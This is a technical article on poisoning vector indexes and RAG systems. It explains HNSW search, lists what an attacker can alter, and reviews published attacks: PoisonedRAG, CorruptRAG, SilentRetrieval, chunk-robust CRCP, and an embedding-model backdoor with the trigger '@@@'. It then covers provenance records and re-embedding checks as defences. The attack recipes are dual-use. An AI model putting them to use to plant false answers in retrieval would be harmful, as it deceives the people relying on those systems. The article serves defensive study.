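# Poisoned vector indexes: provenance, integrity hashes and adversarial neighbours in approximate nearest-neighbour search

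## How a vector index stores and finds records

A vector index is a data structure that holds texts, images or other items as lists of numbers, known as vectors, and returns the items whose vectors lie closest to the vector of a query. Search engines, recommendation systems and many assistants that companies build on language models rely on such indexes. *The Faiss library* (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024), the paper on Meta's open-source software for vector search, also describes content-moderation systems that compare a new image with images people have already labelled as violations. Poisoning an index means adding or altering something in it so that a query returns items it otherwise would not.

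The basic unit is the record, a stored item made up of an identifier, the source text or image, its vector and its metadata. These parts are often stored separately. Faiss, for example, stores only vectors and integer identifiers, so the text is kept in another store and linked to its vector only by the identifier.

### From a document to an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program looks up passages in an index and gives them to a language model with the user's question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) named the method and describes a system simple enough to follow one document through.

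Lewis and colleagues split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million separate passages of 100 words each, a step known as chunking. They used an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text or image into a vector, to convert each passage, and stored the vectors in an index. When a user asks "Who is the President of Peru?", a companion network turns the question into a vector of the same kind. The index returns the few passages whose vectors match it best (five or ten during training), the program joins them to the question, and a language model writes its answer from the combined text. Newer systems keep much of this design. For example, *SPARC-RAG* (2026) uses the same 100-word Wikipedia passages for some of its tests, with a more recent embedding model.

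Replacing the index can change a system's answers without retraining the model. Lewis and colleagues tested this with two indexes of Wikipedia, one from December 2016 and one from 2018. They listed 82 world leaders who had changed between the two dates and put the same questions to the same trained model with each index. The model named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index, and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. Accuracy fell to 12% when it used the 2018 index for 2016 leaders, and to 4% when it used the 2016 index for 2018 leaders. Lewis and colleagues present this as an advantage because an owner can update what the system knows by replacing the index, but anyone else who can write to the index can also change what the system knows. The index does not fully determine the answers, since on one set of questions the model still answered correctly in 11.8% of the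 cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer.

The search uses only vectors, while the language model receives only text. No step between them checks that a record's vector came from the text stored with it.

### Distance, top k and recall

Douze and colleagues call the division of labour between the embedding model and the index an "embedding contract". The model's makers train it so that distance between vectors reflects the similarity the task needs, and the index finds the nearest vectors as accurately as it can under the agreed distance measure. The contract does not cover whether the texts are true or who supplied them.

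Three measures of how close two vectors are are common. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between them, the square root of the summed squared differences. The inner product multiplies the corresponding numbers in the two vectors and adds the results. Cosine similarity is the inner product divided by the lengths of both vectors, so only their directions count. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher means more alike. Suppose the query is (1, 0) and the index holds two vectors, u = (4, 3) and v = (0.6, 0.8).

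| Measure | u = (4, 3) | v = (0.6, 0.8) | Closer to the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.8 | 0.6 | u |
| Inner product | 4 | 0.6 | u |
| Euclidean distance | 4.24 | 0.89 | v |
| Euclidean distance after scaling to length 1 | 0.63 | 0.89 | u |

The first and third rows give different rankings because u is closer to the query in direction but farther from it in distance. When every vector has length 1, the squared Euclidean distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so the two measures give the same ranking. Many pipelines therefore normalise their vectors, scaling them to length 1. In an index that uses the inner product without normalising, doubling a vector's length doubles its score, so anyone checking an index needs to know which measure it uses and whether the operator enforces the scaling.

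The "top k" are the k records a search returns as closest. Exact search compares the query with every stored vector, so it always returns the true top k. Approximate nearest-neighbour (ANN) search compares the query with only some of them and may miss a few of the true top k. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases*, measure this loss by recall, the number of true nearest records among those returned, divided by k. If the five nearest records are numbers 1 to 5 and the index returns 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9, recall is 4/5, or 0.8.

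Published figures usually average recall over many queries, so an index that finds all the nearest records for 99 queries and none for the hundredth still scores 0.99. Douze and colleagues point out that some papers use "recall@k" to mean the share of the k nearest records that the search found, while others use it to mean how often the single nearest record was among the k results. A more important limit for poisoning is that recall is measured against an exact search over the stored vectors, whatever those vectors are. If a poisoned record really is the nearest to a query, returning it counts as a correct result.

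### Exact search and its shortcuts

The time exact search takes grows in proportion to the number of records. Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Poisoning the Neighborhood*, measured 70.5 milliseconds per query for exact search over 500,000 documents, against 0.7 milliseconds for HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), a graph-based form of ANN search. They conclude that exact search is ill-suited to large deployments, and they list Azure AI Search, Amazon OpenSearch Service, Elasticsearch and MongoDB Vector Search among the products that use HNSW. That conclusion depends on traffic as well as size. An internal tool with a handful of users can probably tolerate 70 milliseconds per query, and *SPARC-RAG* still uses exact search on its Wikipedia passages. Douze and colleagues say that fast search needs a shortcut beyond roughly 10,000 vectors, but that exact search is sometimes the best choice.

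Two shortcuts other than graphs are widespread, and operators often combine them. An inverted file index (IVF) groups the vectors into cells around central points and searches only the cells nearest to the query. *Fast-MWEM* (2026), a paper on private data release that compares several index types, uses settings that would divide a million vectors into 2,000 cells and search ten of them per query. If the cells were of equal size, each query would search about 5,000 vectors, or half a per cent. A record in any other cell cannot be returned, however close it is to the query. Product quantization saves memory by cutting each vector into pieces and replacing each piece with the number of the most similar entry in a small learned table. A vector of 768 numbers at four bytes each takes 3,072 bytes, but only 64 bytes when cut into 64 pieces with a one-byte code for each. The distances become estimates,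 and different vectors can have the same code.

### How HNSW inserts a record

HNSW stores a graph in which every record has a neighbour list, which holds its outgoing links to other records. The graph has layers. The base layer contains every record, and each layer above it contains a much smaller random selection from the layer below, so its links span longer distances. Malkov and Yashunin, who devised the method, build the graph by inserting records one at a time (*Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search using Hierarchical Navigable Small World graphs*, 2016).

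To insert a record, the algorithm first randomly chooses the highest layer on which the record will appear. It draws a number U between 0 and 1 and computes −ln(U)/ln(M), rounded down, where M is the number of links a new record makes on each layer. With M = 16, about one record in 16 reaches the first layer above the base, and about one in 256 reaches the second.

The algorithm then searches for candidate neighbours for the new record. It starts at the entry point, a fixed record on the highest layer, and moves greedily, each time stepping to the neighbour closest to the new vector. When no neighbour is closer than the current record, it drops down a layer. On the layers that will hold the new record, it searches more widely and keeps up to efConstruction candidates per layer, a number that the operator sets.

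A selection rule then decides which candidates get a link. The algorithm goes through them from nearest to farthest and accepts a candidate only if it is closer to the new record than to any neighbour already accepted. A candidate just behind an accepted neighbour gets no link, because a search can reach it through that neighbour, while a candidate in another direction gets one. Malkov and Yashunin introduced the rule with clustered data in mind. When each record linked only to its nearest candidates, searches got stuck at the edges of clusters and the index could not reach high recall.

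The algorithm adds the chosen neighbours to the new record's list and adds the new record to each neighbour's list. Each list has a maximum length, which Malkov and Yashunin recommend setting to 2M links on the base layer. If a neighbour's list exceeds the maximum, the algorithm applies the selection rule to that list again and drops the links that fail. It keeps the links in the other direction, so a record can still link to a neighbour that no longer links back. Inserting one record can therefore change the neighbour lists of records that nobody edited.

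The finished graph also depends on the order in which records were inserted. In *The Impacts of Data, Ordering, and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Recall*, Elliott and Clark (2024) inserted the same vectors in different orders, sorted by the number of independent directions in which the data around each vector varied, and recall dropped by as much as 12.8 percentage points. On product images from online shops, changing only the order of the categories changed recall by up to 8 points. Neither case involved an attacker, so a shift in recall after a rebuild is weak evidence of tampering.

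### How HNSW searches

A query takes nearly the same route as a new record. The search starts at the top layer. On each upper layer, the algorithm keeps only the closest record it has found, moves greedily until no neighbour is closer to the query, and then drops down a layer.

On the base layer, the algorithm widens the search by keeping two lists: candidates whose neighbours it has yet to examine, and the best records found so far, up to efSearch of them. At each step it takes the nearest unexamined candidate, computes the distance from the query to each of that candidate's unvisited neighbours, and keeps those closer to the query than the farthest record on the second list, or all of them while that list has room. It stops when the nearest remaining candidate is farther from the query than every record on the second list, and returns the k best.

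A larger efSearch makes the search slower and usually raises recall. Defaults differ widely between products. In Elliott and Clark's 2024 survey, the default was 10 in hnswlib (the reference implementation), Chroma and Redis, 40 in PGVector, 100 in Weaviate and 128 in Qdrant, while several systems set efSearch to k.

It is unclear how much the upper layers contribute. Malkov and Yashunin found that these layers sped up searches even on random 1,024-dimensional vectors, though far less than on four-dimensional ones. Munyampirwa, Lakshman and Coleman (2024), in *Down with the Hierarchy*, compared layered HNSW with its base layer alone on 13 benchmark datasets of one million to 100 million vectors and found no consistent difference in speed or recall on high-dimensional data. They suspect that hubs do the upper layers' routing instead. A hub is a record that is among the nearest neighbours of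 unusually many queries, and they propose that a search passes mostly through hubs in its early steps. Their measurements support this unevenly, since visits concentrated on a few records as dimension rose under Euclidean distance, but much less so under cosine distance, which is often used for learned embeddings. The hypothesis is still a reason to monitor hubs, because a record that many searches pass through influences even queries that never return it.

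### A graph of five records

For example, suppose the records are points in a plane, A(0, 0), B(3, 0), C(6, 0), D(9, 0) and T(10, 0.5), inserted in that order into a single layer with at most two links each. When C is inserted, it links to B, its nearest candidate. The selection rule excludes A because A is 6 away from C but only 3 from B. D links only to C for the same reason. T links to D, which is about 1.12 away, but not to C, which is about 4.03 from T and only 3 from D. B and A are also closer to D than to T, so they are excluded too. The result is a chain, A–B–C–D–T.

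Now let the query be (10, 0), with A as the entry point and efSearch = 1.

| Record examined | New neighbour found | Neighbour's distance to the query |
|---|---|---|
| A (distance 10) | B | 7 |
| B | C | 4 |
| C | D | 1 |
| D | T | 0.5 |
| T | none | search stops |

The search returns T, which is the nearest record, so recall at k = 1 is 1. Returning the two nearest records, T and D, requires an efSearch of at least 2, and the search finds both at that setting. The search saves no work in a graph this small, because it computes the distance to all five records. In a large index, a walk of a few dozen steps can avoid computing the distance to most records.

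The walk succeeds because at every record some link leads closer to the query. The algorithm cannot guarantee this. If the same five records were linked differently, a search could stop before reaching T.

### Hashes and signatures

Those links are ordinary data. Faiss' *File HNSW.h*, a page of the library's code documentation, shows that all the neighbour lists are stored in one long array of numbers, with the entry point stored separately as a single number. The search uses both without checking them, so they need protection as well as the texts and vectors. Two cryptographic tools provide much of that protection.

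A cryptographic hash function turns any sequence of bytes into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for SHA-256). The same bytes always give the same hash, and there is no known practical way to find different bytes with the same hash. Anyone who saved a record's hash last month can recompute it today to check whether the bytes have changed, but this won't reveal who changed them or whether they were sound to begin with. In the simplest scheme that Zhou and colleagues describe, one hash covers a record's identifier, neighbour list and vector, so a change to any of them changes the hash.

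A signer uses a private key to compute a digital signature over some bytes, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed exactly those bytes. In the same scheme, the owner of the index signs the entry point's identifier together with the root of a Merkle tree, a single hash that represents all the records. A valid signature does not show that the records are accurate, and it shows that the owner signed them only if the owner has kept the private key secret.

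Anyone protecting or auditing an index needs to know who made each record, whether it has changed since, and whether the search still finds what it should. Signatures help establish who made a record, and hashes help detect changes to it. The search itself must be tested separately, because a graph search can miss the record nearest to a query even when every record in the graph is genuine and unaltered.

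## List what an attacker can change, from source text to embedding model

An attacker can change what a query returns by altering the source text, the embedding model, the stored vectors, the metadata, the links in the search graph, the index file or the list of results sent to the user. Each change requires different access and leaves different traces, so a check that detects one may miss another.

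| What the attacker changes | Access needed | Effect on retrieval | Check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source text | A page, upload form or shared folder that the index takes texts from | A text ranks high for chosen queries and puts a false claim in front of the reader | Provenance and screening of new texts; a hash reveals edits to old ones |
| Embedding model | The model's training data or weights, or a way to get a doctored copy installed | Texts with a hidden trigger get vectors in a place the attacker chose | Comparing the file's hash with the maker's; comparing rankings with those of an independent model |
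| Stored vector | Write access to the index, or a dataset of ready-made vectors that the operator imports | A record appears for queries unrelated to its text, or disappears from related ones | Recomputing the vector from the text |
| Metadata | Write access to the record store | A filter on date, owner or language wrongly admits or excludes a record | A hash that covers the metadata as well |
| Neighbour list | Write access to the graph in memory or on disk | Searches no longer reach some records, or take a different route | A hash of the list; comparison with exact search |
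| Index file | Write access to storage or backups | Any of the changes above, for all records at once, or a return to an old version | A hash of the file together with a version number |
| Returned answer | Control of the search service or of the connection to it | Results go missing or change order although the index is intact | A proof that the user's software can verify, or the same query on a trusted copy |

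The rows on metadata, index files and returned answers are based on how an index stores and returns records, not on measured attacks. Lewis and colleagues tested the effect of swapping in an outdated index, which gives some idea of the damage an attacker could do by restoring an old index file. The old file would still match its old hash, so the operator must also record which version is current.

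Changing source text usually requires the least access. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) lists edited Wikipedia pages, fake news, malicious websites and company insiders as possible routes, and cites an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Changing stored vectors normally requires write access, unless the operator imports them. Platforms such as Hugging Face offer datasets with precomputed vectors, and *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) warns that users often load these on the assumption that each vector represents its text. An attacker who can only add records can still partly change neighbour lists, because HNSW rewrites the lists of existing records when it inserts a new one.

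*Embedding and Index Poisoning*, an entry in the threat catalogue of FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, describes malicious vectors that enter through ingestion endpoints and either lower search quality or steer results. It points to three controls: validating vectors before indexing, restricting who may create, delete or roll back an index, and limiting how fast anyone can add records. These controls are sensible for stored vectors and index files, but they would do little against a single plausible text that arrives by the normal route and receives an ordinary vector from the operator's own model.

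### Promoting, hiding and degrading

An attacker may want to promote a record, such as an advertisement or a false claim, in the results for chosen queries. Another may want to hide a record, such as a safety warning or a competitor's product. A third may want to fill the results of as many queries as possible with useless records until people stop relying on the index.

A search returns only k results, so promoting one record often pushes another out. Li, Zhou and colleagues took 100 target queries, assigned ten advertisements to each and gave every advertisement an opening tuned to its query. At least one advertisement reached the top ten for every target query. On three datasets, the advertisements filled between 72% and 97% of the top ten places, and recall fell by the same number of percentage points. The fall is visible only because they compared the results with the nearest records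 in the clean database, not the poisoned one.

On ordinary queries, the same advertisements appeared in the top ten at most 0.2% of the time. An operator who monitors average search quality would probably not notice them, so a test for promotion has to include queries that an attacker might want to influence. A test for hiding needs a list of important records and the queries that should return them. It has to cover more than displacement, because an attacker can also hide a record by changing its vector or metadata, or by cutting the links that lead to it.

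Degradation shows up in ordinary queries if the operator has a clean copy for comparison. An attacker who can write vectors directly does not need to find suitable words and can place records near the centre of the data, where they are close to many queries. An attacker who can add only text has to work through the embedding model, and most published attacks start from this text-only access.

### How a poisoned text changes an answer

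Corpus poisoning means inserting texts into the collection that an index covers. Zhong and colleagues published an early version in 2023 that targeted only retrieval. *RevPRAG* (2024), a paper on detecting poisoned passages, describes the method as altering a text's tokens (words or fragments of words) to make it more similar to a set of training queries. The attacker needs the embedding model's weights. The resulting texts can rank high for many questions, but they are meaningless, so they contain no claim that a language model could repeat.

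In PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues set two conditions for a poisoned text. It must be among the top k for the target question (the retrieval condition), and a language model that reads it must give the attacker's answer (the generation condition). The two can conflict, since a text identical to the question would certainly rank high but would not suggest any answer. PoisonedRAG therefore builds each text from two parts, one for each condition.

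Suppose the question is "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and the attacker wants the answer "Tim Cook", an example from the paper. The attacker first asks a language model to write about 30 words that would lead a reader to that answer, and gets a short news-like passage about Cook leaving Apple for a new post. The attacker then has a language model answer the question using only this passage, and asks for a new passage if the answer isn't "Tim Cook". This took one to three attempts on average. Finally, the attacker puts the question in front of the passage, reasoning that the text most similar to the question is the question itself.

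None of these steps requires access to the target system's embedding model, its language model or the texts already in the index. An attacker who has the embedding model's weights can tune the opening words instead of copying the question. Tuning took about 26 seconds per text, and on Natural Questions, a set of real search questions, tuning and copying both succeeded on 97% of the targets.

For the main experiment, Zou and colleagues chose 100 questions from each of three datasets and inserted five poisoned texts per question. The Natural Questions collection held 2,681,468 clean texts, and the system retrieved five texts for each question. Without an attack, it answered 70% of the questions correctly. They also tested incomplete versions of the attack, which show why both conditions matter.

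| Text inserted, five per question | Share of the five retrieved texts that were poisoned | Questions that received the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Meaningless tokens, as in the 2023 attack | 99% | 1% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| The question followed by the false passage | 96% | 97% |

The first two rows satisfy the retrieval condition but change almost no answers. The false passage works without the question in front of it, though the index misses about half of the copies. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several pages, the false passage alone took 99% of the places and changed every answer, so copying the question is not always necessary.

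The experiment's design makes the 97% success rate higher than a typical attack would achieve. The system retrieved five texts and the attacker had supplied five, so the language model's context contained almost nothing else. Zou and colleagues also counted a success whenever the target answer appeared anywhere in the output. When they checked by hand, the rate fell from 97% to 92% for GPT-4 but rose to 98% for PaLM 2, the default model. Every question had one short factual answer. The result shows that an attacker who can fill the whole context controls the answer, but it doesn't show what one poisoned text can do among legitimate ones.

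### Attacks with one text per question

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They first looked at 50 questions from Natural Questions and found that most had fewer than three texts supporting the correct answer among the top five, so five poisoned texts would easily outnumber them. When they restricted PoisonedRAG to a single text, it changed between 52% and 75% of the answers, depending on the language model and on whether the attacker had the embedding model's weights.

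Their own attack, CorruptRAG, uses the single text to discredit the others. The text repeats the question, describes the correct answer as an error found in many outdated sources, and states that the latest data confirm the attacker's answer. The attack changed 85% to 97% of the answers on the same questions. The attacker has to know the correct answer, but can usually get it by asking the system beforehand.

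A second version has a language model rewrite the statement as a natural passage, so that it also affects related questions. A text that answers "What century do we live in?" with the 19th should also make the system say yes when asked whether we live in the 19th century. Neither version contains an instruction to the model that answers the question, which makes both harder to detect. A language model that Zhang and colleagues used as a detector caught 95% of the texts with explicit instructions but only 10% of CorruptRAG's, and it wrongly flagged 20% of clean texts.

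CorruptRAG's basic template is easy to recognise once it is known. Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, tried to make the poisoned text read like the documents around it. The attack starts from the passage that already ranks first for the target question. A program replaces several tokens at a time to keep the passage close to the question, and rejects any version whose perplexity, computed with a small language model, is too high. Perplexity is low for predictable, fluent text and high for jumbled words. A language model then adds a sentence that makes the false claim in the style of the passage.

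The first stage is necessary. When Qian skipped it and added the sentence to the original passage, the retrieval success rate at k = 10 was only 38.2%, because even a well-fitting sentence shifts the vector of the whole passage. With both stages, the rate was 84.6% in a collection of 361,000 passages. Perplexity averaged 32.4, compared with 28.4 for genuine passages and 412.6 for PoisonedRAG's. Ten annotators found 14.7% of the fluent texts suspicious, compared with 56.7% of PoisonedRAG's and 7.3% of genuine passages. With 150 texts of each kind, the study was too small to establish whether readers can tell the fluent texts from genuine passages.

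The answers changed less often than the rankings did. The system endorsed the attacker's answer for 57.5% of the questions, as judged by a second language model. That figure may overstate the attack's success, since passages from which Qian left out the false claim still scored 21.3%. PoisonedRAG scored 48.2% in the same test, about half its original 97%. Qian inserted one text instead of five, used a judge instead of searching the output for the answer, and chose a different collection and different target answers. Success rates from different papers are therefore a poor basis for ranking attacks or comparing the safety of systems.

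The attacker needs the weights of an embedding model for the optimisation, but not necessarily the target's. Qian prepared texts with Contriever, an openly available model, and tested them on five other retrieval systems, two of which used commercial embedding models. The average retrieval success rate was 64.7%. A larger collection helped the defender somewhat. At 21 million passages, the success rate on Contriever was 74.2%, and 41.5% of the answers changed.

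### Attacks without a target question

All the single-text attacks require the attacker to know the target question in advance. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that works without it and aims to degrade search results. A program takes an existing document and searches for different words that produce nearly the same vector. The new text ranks about where the original does for any query, but is useless to the reader. The program turned "How do I set up a VPN?" into a jumble of repeated words whose vector had a similarity of 0.88 to the original's.

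The attack on a whole collection divides it into clusters and imitates the document nearest to the centre of each. On Touché-2020, a collection of 382,545 argumentative texts, inserting about 38 fakes (0.01% of the collection's size) was enough for a high success rate. The definition of success is loose, because a fake only has to rank above the lowest-ranked relevant document. This is easy when a query has 19 relevant documents, as in Touché-2020, and hard when it has one or two. In a separate test, where the fakes imitated the document ranked first for a query, the success rate was 98.6% on Touché-2020 and 4.3% on Quora, where a query has 1.6 relevant documents on average.

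The share of queries with a fake in the top ten is easier to interpret. For the method of Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, it ranged from 32% to 50% across six collections. A version of the older token-replacement method did better on every collection, with 45% to 77%, but took about seven and a half minutes per text instead of two. Its texts also had perplexities above 6,000, compared with 159 to 522 for the newer method. A perplexity filter would have trouble catching the newer texts, though a reader would see at once that they are nonsense.

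### Chunking and reranking

Most of these experiments store each text whole and pass the nearest ones directly to the language model. Many working systems split documents into chunks first and add a reranker after the search, a second model that reads the query together with each retrieved passage and reorders the passages. Because the reranker compares the actual words, it can reject a passage that ranked high only because of its vector.

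In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three older attacks, including PoisonedRAG, with and without chunking and reranking. With plain retrieval, the attacks changed between 84% and 96% of the answers across three datasets and six language models. With chunking and reranking, they changed between 12% and 37%.

This is partly because chunking breaks up the poisoned text. Nie and colleagues divide the best chunk's similarity to the query by the whole document's similarity to it. With chunks of 128 characters, the median ratio for the older attacks was between 0.30 and 0.34, and all their texts fell below 0.70, the level at which the reranker reliably kept a chunk. One chunk may contain the copied question and another the false claim, so neither is much use to the attacker.

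In reply, Nie and colleagues built CRCP, an attack that makes every chunk complete on its own. A language model drafts a neutral, encyclopaedic passage that states the false answer. A program then replaces tokens to maximise a weighted sum over many possible chunkings: the similarity to the query, plus twice the reranker's score, plus half a coherence measure, minus 0.3 times the change in similarity when the chunk boundaries move. The attacker does not need to know the target's chunk size, and can use open models of the same type in place of the target's own. CRCP changed 89% to 96% of answers in the full pipeline.

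Smaller chunks made the attack less successful but didn't stop it. With 128-character chunks, it changed about 80% to 86% of the answers. Late chunking, which embeds the whole document before dividing it and so mixes the surrounding text into each chunk's vector, lowered this to between 70% and 77%. However, 128 characters is about 20 words, a fifth the length of the passages Lewis and colleagues used, and chunks that short would probably also hurt ordinary searches.

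It is less clear which part of CRCP contributes most. Nie and colleagues write that removing the reranker's score does the most damage, but their table shows a larger drop without the coherence term (to 43.4%) than without the reranker's score (to 55.8%). The text and table both show that similarity to the query is not enough on its own, since an attack optimised only for that changed 14.2% of the answers.

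Chunking and reranking may also protect less generally than results against the older attacks suggest. When Qian added a reranker to a system under the SilentRetrieval attack, the share of changed answers fell only from 57.5% to 46.8%. Qian's texts were about 100 tokens long, went into the index whole, and were built from passages that already matched the question. Length probably matters for PoisonedRAG as well. A question and a 30-word passage come to roughly 230 characters, which would fit into one chunk of 512. The versions that Nie and colleagues tested kept only about 70% of their similarity even at that chunk size, so they were presumably longer. Operators who want to rely on chunking and reranking as a defence should test them with short texts and with an attack designed for their own settings.

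### Backdoors in the embedding model

An attacker who can influence the embedding model's training can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that applies only when the input contains a certain trigger. The attacker adds training examples that pair text containing the trigger with a vector of the attacker's choice. After training, the model gives any text containing the trigger a vector close to the chosen one, while other texts keep their usual vectors.

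Li, Zhou and colleagues carried out such an attack with the trigger "@@@" and the target "apple pie". They fine-tuned an embedding model, training it further on additional examples, so that an input containing "@@@" would receive nearly the same vector as the same input with "apple pie" in place of the trigger. Inputs without the trigger had to keep their original vectors. The researchers then appended "@@@" to a small number of randomly chosen texts and inserted these into databases of 100,000 records. A person would still read the texts as being about their original subjects, but in the index their vectors lay near those of recipes.

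The test used 50 queries that contained "apple pie" and 1,000 that did not.

| Queries | Dataset | Retrieval success rate at k = 10 | Share of top ten places with poisoned records |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "apple pie" | HotpotQA | 100% | 40.7% |
| With "apple pie" | MS MARCO | 92.6% | 23.0% |
| With "apple pie" | Natural Questions | 100% | 26.4% |
| Without "apple pie" | HotpotQA | 0.2% | 0.02% |
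| Without "apple pie" | MS MARCO | 0% | 0% |
| Without "apple pie" | Natural Questions | 0% | 0% |

For the target queries, recall fell by 28.8 percentage points on HotpotQA and 15.8 on Natural Questions. On MS MARCO it rose by 1.8 points, which is hard to reconcile with poisoned records taking 23% of the places. Recall on the other queries did not fall on any dataset, so the model would have passed a routine quality test. Li, Zhou and colleagues tested only one trigger and one target, both of which they chose. Their experiment shows that the attack can work, but provides little evidence about how many triggers one model could hold or how easily a defender could find them.

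A defender who learns that a model has a backdoor, but doesn't know the trigger, can't tell which of its vectors are bad and has to suspect them all, even though most are probably fine. Any record might contain the trigger, which could be a rare word rather than something as conspicuous as "@@@". Recomputing a vector from its text exposes a planted vector, but it doesn't expose a backdoored one, because the same model produces the same misplaced vector again.

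A hash of the model file would reveal whether someone altered it after the maker published it. But if the maker's training data already contained the poisoned examples, the published file contains the backdoor and the hash matches.

Comparing the embedding model's rankings with those of an independently trained model can reveal more. Their vectors can't be compared directly because each model has its own coordinates. A record that one model ranks in the top ten for "apple pie" and the other ranks near the bottom is worth inspecting. Models that haven't been tampered with also disagree, so this check produces false alarms, and it finds a backdoor only if the sample includes both a record with the trigger and a query near the target.

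An operator who replaces the model must also replace the vectors, because a query vector from the new model cannot be compared with record vectors from the old one. For an index like that of Lewis and colleagues, the operator would need stored copies of the source texts to embed all 21 million passages again. The texts with "@@@" could stay in the collection during the change, because a model without the backdoor would most likely treat the trigger as three odd characters and place each text by its actual subject.

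## Keep a provenance record for every stored vector

An operator who suspects tampering has to know which text each vector came from and which model produced it. A provenance record is a signed statement of both for one stored vector. Operators mostly have to build these records themselves. Wanger (2026), in *VectorSmuggle*, surveyed seven widely used vector stores, including Qdrant, Pinecone and pgvector, and found none with a built-in check of where vectors came from or whether they had changed. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that none of four AI vendors, including OpenAI and Google, provides cryptographic provenance for the collections its tools search.

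### What the record contains

The example below describes one 100-word chunk of a web page. The hashes are shortened, and all values except the model's name and revision are invented.

| Field | Example | Reason for keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Record identifier | manuals-2026 / doc-0417 / chunk-07 | Prevents reuse of the provenance record for another item or index |
| Source address | https://example.org/manuals/ladders.html | Finds every other record from the same source |
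| Time of retrieval | 2026-10-05, 08:12:44 UTC | Identifies the version of a page that may have changed since |
| Hash of the source file | sha256:5b1e…c904 | Confirms that the saved copy is the file the operator fetched |
| Parser and chunker | html-text 2.3.1; splitter 1.8.0, 100 words, no overlap | Another version might extract different text or cut it elsewhere |
| Character range | 4,210 to 4,835 of the extracted text | Locates the passage in its document |
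| Hash of the chunk | sha256:e07a…11d8 | Reveals any edit to the stored text |
| Embedding model | all-MiniLM-L6-v2, revision 1110a243; files sha256:93cc…7f20 | Allows someone else to compute the vector again |
| Embedding settings | 256-token limit, mean pooling, scaled to length 1 | The same model gives different vectors under different settings |
| Hash of the vector | sha256:2d64…a9b3 (384 numbers, 32 bits each) | Reveals any change to the stored numbers |
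| Approved by | J. Ortiz, 2026-10-05 | Names the person who decided to admit the text |
| Key and signature | ingest-2026-10; kX3v…Qw | Shows which key signed all the fields above |

A checker can use the saved file, the parser version and the character range to cut out the chunk again and compare it with the stored text. The embedding model's settings matter as much as its name. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) recommends signing the model revision, the tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens), the length limit, the pooling method (which combines the model's output for each token into one vector) and the normalisation. If the index compresses its vectors, the paper adds the hash of the codebook, the table used for compression.

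Wanger's open protocol, VectorPin, includes the core fields of this record: the model, hashes of the text and vector, the time, and the signature. The remaining fields fit into an optional section that the signature also covers. The signer and the verifier must turn the record into exactly the same bytes, or valid records will fail verification. VectorPin therefore sorts the field names, removes spaces, fixes the byte order of the vector's numbers, and converts accented letters to one standard form before hashing.

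A VectorPin checker reports an altered vector, an altered text, an unexpected model and an unknown signing key as separate results. Wanger suggests quarantining a record whose vector has changed, whereas a changed text may only mean that an earlier step in the pipeline has changed. The identifier is optional in VectorPin, but without it an attacker could copy a valid record, with its text and vector, into another collection. Even with the identifier, deleting a record doesn't cause any signature check to fail, so detecting deletion requires a hash tree over the whole index.

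### Embedding the text again

The re-embedding check can detect a vector that was already wrong at signing, which the hash in a provenance record can't. A program re-embeds the stored chunk with the recorded model and settings, then computes the cosine similarity between the new vector and the stored one. If the text is about ladder safety but its stored vector lies among those for recipes, the similarity is low and the program flags the record.

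Feretzakis and Papaspyridis studied small offline devices that receive signed packages of texts with precomputed vectors. Their attacker controls the publisher and pairs harmless texts with vectors chosen to steer the search. The signature is valid because the publisher's key signed the package, and reviewers who read the texts find nothing wrong, so only comparing each text with its vector exposes the mismatch.

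The check can also detect when someone changes the text but leaves the stored vector alone. A small edit, such as deleting the word "not", may change the embedding too little to notice, so the chunk's hash is the better check for small edits.

An exact comparison would reject many honest vectors. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and the order depends on the processor and on how many texts the program embeds at once. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured a deviation of at most 0.04° between a desktop processor and a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer. Running the model with 8-bit integers to save time has a much larger effect. To accept 99.9% of the honest vectors from one small model, they had to allow a difference of 25.3°. The vector for a text also depended on which other texts were in the same batch.

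A light revision to the embedding model may shift vectors slightly, but no useful tolerance covers a switch to a different model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends storing the model and version with every vector because such a switch silently invalidates all earlier similarities. The operator should check each vector with the version that made it, which requires keeping the old model's files. This may be impossible if the model was hosted and the vendor has withdrawn it.

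### How much a tolerance gives away

Any tolerance lets an attacker alter a stored vector slightly without failing the check. Suppose the correct record lies 40° from a query and its closest competitor lies 45° away, so the query's margin is 5°. If the check accepts vectors up to an angle α from the recomputed one, an attacker can turn the competitor's vector by α towards the query, and the competitor ranks first if α is larger than the margin. A minimum cosine of 0.999 allows a turn of 2.56°, which is less than the margin, but a minimum of 0.99 allows 8.11°, which is enough to put the competitor first.

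The exposed share of a set of queries is the fraction whose margin is below arccos τ, where τ is the lowest cosine similarity the check accepts. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis computed this share for two embedding models, using questions about 950 Wikipedia passages.

| Lowest cosine accepted | Angle allowed | Queries exposed, BGE-M3 | Queries exposed, MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99999976 (difference between processors) | 0.04° | 0.49% | 0.24% |
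| 0.99999 | 0.26° | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| 0.999 | 2.56° | 24.6% | 16.8% |
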